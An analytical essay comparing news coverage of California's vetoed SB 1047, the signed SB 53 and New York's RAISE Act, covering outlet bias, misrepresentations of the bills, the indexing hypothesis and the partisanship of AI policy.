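The conservative Washington Examiner's *Newsom vetos ‘well-intentioned’ AI safety bill* (2024) called the proposed rules "sweeping", but its headline quoted Newsom's praise for the bill's intentions. The headline of the syndicated New York Times story on SB 53 also used "sweeping", so the word doesn't indicate an outlet's politics.

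In *Newsom Signs SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Law*, the news aggregator VT News counted 16 sources covering the signing. It rated eight of them left, three centre and two right. It did not rate the other three and excluded them from its headline figure of 62 percent left. These counts don't measure the tone of the coverage, and they depend on which outlets the service follows and how it rates them. With only two sources rated right, even a careful reading of every article would reveal little about how conservative outlets treated the law.

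The legislature's votes don't show that SB 1047 was more divisive than SB 53. The state Senate passed SB 1047 by 32–1 in May 2024, according to the website California Compute. It passed SB 53 by 37–0 in May 2025, but the bill's final vote that September was 29–8. The comparison is rough because the votes came at different stages and on different texts, but it suggests that the fierce argument in 2024 took place mostly outside the legislature, among companies, researchers, celebrities and members of Congress.

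Polling shows no clear sign of a party split over SB 1047 either. Brice cited a YouGov poll in which nearly 80 percent of voters nationally supported the bill. Support that broad would have to include many Republicans, though Brice did not give the wording of the question, which matters because few voters had read the bill.

### Editorials and opinion pieces

In covering the veto of SB 1047, the Los Angeles Times and Fortune both told readers about opinions they had published themselves. The Los Angeles Times listed its own editorial board among the bill's supporters, alongside Musk and the Center for AI Safety. Fortune had run an op-ed in which Fei-Fei Li of Stanford argued that the bill would harm American innovation. Brice mentioned the op-ed in Fortune's report on the veto and added that Li's own start-up had raised $230 million.

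Editorials on SB 53 are harder to find. The clearest opinion piece against it is Albergotti's Semafor column, which is mainly about the laws that might follow. David Grossman of the Consumer Technology Association made the same argument to The New York Times, calling state regulation a "slippery slope" that would lead from California to New York and Texas.

This was a change from 2024, when opponents said SB 1047 would do immediate damage. A prediction about future laws is harder to disprove than a claim about a bill's text, but also less alarming. The shift probably made SB 53 look less threatening, even in its critics' writing.

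Albergotti also reported that the White House saw SB 53 as another reason to block state AI rules. He gave no source beyond "I'm told". Still, in early September, before Newsom had signed the bill, he had noticed a possible conflict between a Republican administration and a Democratic state.

Opinion writing about the RAISE Act came largely from people with a stake in it. Bores defended his own bill in Transformer and later wrote about his campaign for The Nation. Neither piece is an independent editorial endorsement like the one SB 1047 received in Los Angeles.

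### False claims about the bills

Two days before the veto, the Brookings Institution, a think tank, published *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), which examined four claims that opponents had made about SB 1047. The commentary was generally sympathetic to the bill.

Critics of SB 1047 had claimed that developers would have to prove or guarantee that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe. At the time, the bill required "reasonable assurance", which its text said did not mean full or practical certainty.

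The start-up investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. This was based on a clause requiring developers to submit their safety plans under penalty of perjury. But perjury in California requires knowingly stating something false, so an honest mistake about a model would not have been perjury.

Li claimed that the "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI, because developers cannot shut down a model once other people have downloaded it. Brookings found this harder to judge, because a June amendment limited the shutdown requirement for modified and unmodified copies to those the developer controlled, but another part of the text still applied it to "a covered model" without that limit. The final amendments removed the ambiguity.

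SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million. Yet the most widespread claim was that the bill would directly burden start-ups and academics. Li warned about "budding coders and entrepreneurs", and Andreessen Horowitz argued that fine-tuning a model would bring a developer under the bill whatever the cost.

Brookings argued that such claims had changed the bill. Legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a better-established legal standard that probably demanded less of developers. They also replaced the perjury clause with ordinary civil liability for lying to the government. However, some critics had made better arguments for these changes, such as that an ambitious prosecutor could abuse the perjury clause.

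Brookings traced the false claims to letters, op-eds and campaign material, and did not measure how often reporters repeated them. None of the four matched veto articles repeated the claim about jail, and by then the bill no longer contained the clause behind it. The ABC News version of the Associated Press story reported, without a reply, that critics expected the bill to discourage open-source software. It also mentioned opposition from start-ups nine paragraphs before it gave the $100 million threshold, and did not say that the threshold would exempt nearly all start-ups.

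The claim about start-ups came up again in 2025, and reporters included a response to it more often than they had with SB 1047. Nolan printed a rebuttal, and the Associated Press reported Wiener's explanation that start-ups would not face the same reporting requirements, but Lima-Strong included no response. The claim was easier to correct this time because SB 53 had a clear revenue threshold for its heaviest duties.

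Many of the other errors in 2025 probably came from outdated drafts of the bills, not from opponents. Supporters, such as the parents who wrote to Hochul, also created some false impressions. Some coverage still cited the incorrect $10 million fine after Newsom signed SB 53, so mistakes that favoured neither side could also go uncorrected.

Nobody seems to have published a list of misrepresentations of SB 53 or the RAISE Act like the one from Brookings. Opponents of SB 53 had fewer clauses to misrepresent, since the bill contained no perjury penalty, kill switch or new liability for harm. Fewer people may also have been looking for misrepresentations.

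### Why the coverage changed

SB 53's narrower scope is the most obvious explanation for the calmer coverage. Lima-Strong recalled that SB 1047, as first written, would have required developers to determine that a model "lacks hazardous capabilities" before release, and that the bill became a "political lightning rod". SB 53 required companies to publish their own safety plans, which gave opponents less to attack and reporters less conflict to describe.

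But narrowing a bill does not always calm its coverage, which also depends on whether powerful people argue about the bill in public. Wiener had already cut SB 1047 back before the veto. According to KQED, he dropped a proposed state oversight division and the attorney general's power to sue before a catastrophe over negligent safety practices. Marcus called the result "watered down", yet reporters still described a fierce fight. The RAISE Act, by contrast, was a strict bill that received dry coverage when it passed.

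The governor's working group removed one of the main public disagreements. Wiener told KQED in 2024 that Newsom's office had not engaged with him while SB 1047 went through the legislature. A year later, in a statement KQED quoted, he thanked Newsom for convening the group and "working with us to refine the legislation". Li, one of the best-known critics of SB 1047, had helped lead the group, and none of the four signing-day articles quoted her opposing SB 53.

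After the veto, Kousser said that many people in Sacramento could not predict how SB 1047 would affect the industry, and that a veto might have seemed safer when so many industry voices were warning of harm. The group may also have helped with this problem, because its expert report gave Newsom something other than industry warnings to rely on. The report's effect is hard to separate from the effect of the bill being narrower, because the report recommended much of what SB 53 contained.

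Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is a fairly weak explanation for the calmer coverage, because Musk, who owned an AI company, supported SB 1047 without making its coverage any calmer. Anthropic's position was clearer the second time, however. Reporters had disagreed about where it stood on SB 1047. The Associated Press counted it among the bill's proponents, while Brice reported that it had declined to support or oppose the final version. Its clear support for SB 53 in 2025 gave reporters an industry supporter to set against the trade groups, and three of the four signing-day articles quoted Jack Clark in favour of the bill.

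A larger change was that OpenAI and Meta, which had both opposed SB 1047, welcomed SB 53 after Newsom signed it. Nolan still described industry reactions as "divided", although all three AI developers she quoted were positive and the critic she named was from an investment firm. She added, however, that several AI companies had lobbied against the bill.

The companies were polite about SB 53, but they had not accepted state regulation, since much of the industry had shifted its efforts to Congress and to election spending. Coverage of the RAISE Act also fits that shift, because the most combative stories were about spending in an election.

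SB 53 also received less attention. MultiState wrote that SB 1047 had attracted "a massive amount of media and lobbying attention", and Newsom complained in 2024 that the bill had "created its own weather system". According to the Los Angeles Times, more than 125 entertainment figures signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill. The Chamber of Progress replied with an AI-generated rock song that included the words "veto the chains that hold us down". SB 53's supporters had a letter from more than 20 technology and youth safety groups, which entertainment reporters were less likely to cover.

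The matched articles were also shorter in 2025. The four veto stories totaled 75 paragraphs and the four signing stories 52, although Fortune's two articles differed by only two paragraphs and the syndicated version of Gutierrez's story may have lost some text. Shorter articles leave less room to cover a dispute. But editors also give more space to a fight, so low attention is partly a result of calm and not a fully separate cause of it.

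### What indexing predicts

Bennett's indexing hypothesis predicts that the range of views in the news will follow the range of views among officials. The four pairs broadly fit this prediction. In 2024 the Democrats Newsom, Pelosi, Lofgren and Wiener disagreed publicly over SB 1047, and reporters covered the dispute prominently. In 2025 Newsom and Wiener agreed, and none of the four newsrooms reported a Democratic official opposing SB 53. The opponents they quoted were from trade groups and an investment firm, and appeared near the end of the stories.

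How well the hypothesis fits depends on which officials count. California's state senators were nearly unanimous on SB 1047 in May 2024, so a reporter who followed only their votes would have written a calm story. The hypothesis fits that bill only if we also count the governor and members of Congress, who had no vote on it. Anyone who decides which officials to count after reading the coverage can make the hypothesis fit almost any case.

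It also works better for government officials than for companies. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress had objected to SB 53. If reporters gave industry groups the same weight as elected officials, those objections should have appeared much higher in their stories.

Coverage of the RAISE Act was dry early on, when the state Senate was nearly unanimous, and became more critical once Hochul and the bill's Democratic sponsors disagreed over her rewrite, as Bennett's hypothesis would predict. The hypothesis explains less about coverage of the Bores race, where the conflict that interested reporters was mostly between donors.

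### How AI policy becomes partisan

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied why early state AI policy was often bipartisan. They surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and examined four debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Only about 2 percent of the legislators they contacted replied, though the sample resembled state legislators overall, with slightly more Republicans. They did not study news coverage, and their evidence predates both SB 1047 and the 2025 laws.

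They identify four things that can trigger a party split: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to. They call deliberately choosing a favourable area "subsystem shopping". For example, a legislator might present an AI bill as a matter of insurance pricing instead of policing, where the parties already have fixed positions.

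SB 53 avoided most of these triggers. Neither party had an established position on AI-assisted bioweapons, the bill relied on disclosure, which is a milder tool than liability, and Newsom had brought in academics, whom Jacobson and colleagues describe as credible to both parties. SB 1047 did include liability, but it drew opposition from Democrats in Congress, so the dispute did not follow party lines. Kamala Harris and Donald Trump were both seeking support from Silicon Valley that autumn, as KQED noted, so neither campaign had an obvious reason to make the bill a party cause.

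The researchers also found that bipartisan cooperation became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated and AI became tied to issues already associated with one party. News coverage may reflect some of those ties. They cite a 2022 study by Shaikh and Moran, which found that left-leaning outlets were more likely to emphasize the risks of facial recognition, while right-leaning outlets were more likely to promote its security benefits and warn about its abuse by foreign governments. However, facial recognition is closely connected to policing, and frontier models had no such long-standing connection.

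Federal preemption could have divided the parties over the 2025 laws, since it raises the older question of how much power states should have. But they did not divide cleanly, as the US Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium showed. The partisan divide was clearer after Trump's executive order in December. A week later, reporters described Hochul, a Democratic governor, as defying the Republican president. In the four stories about SB 1047's veto, the main elected officials on both sides had been Democrats.
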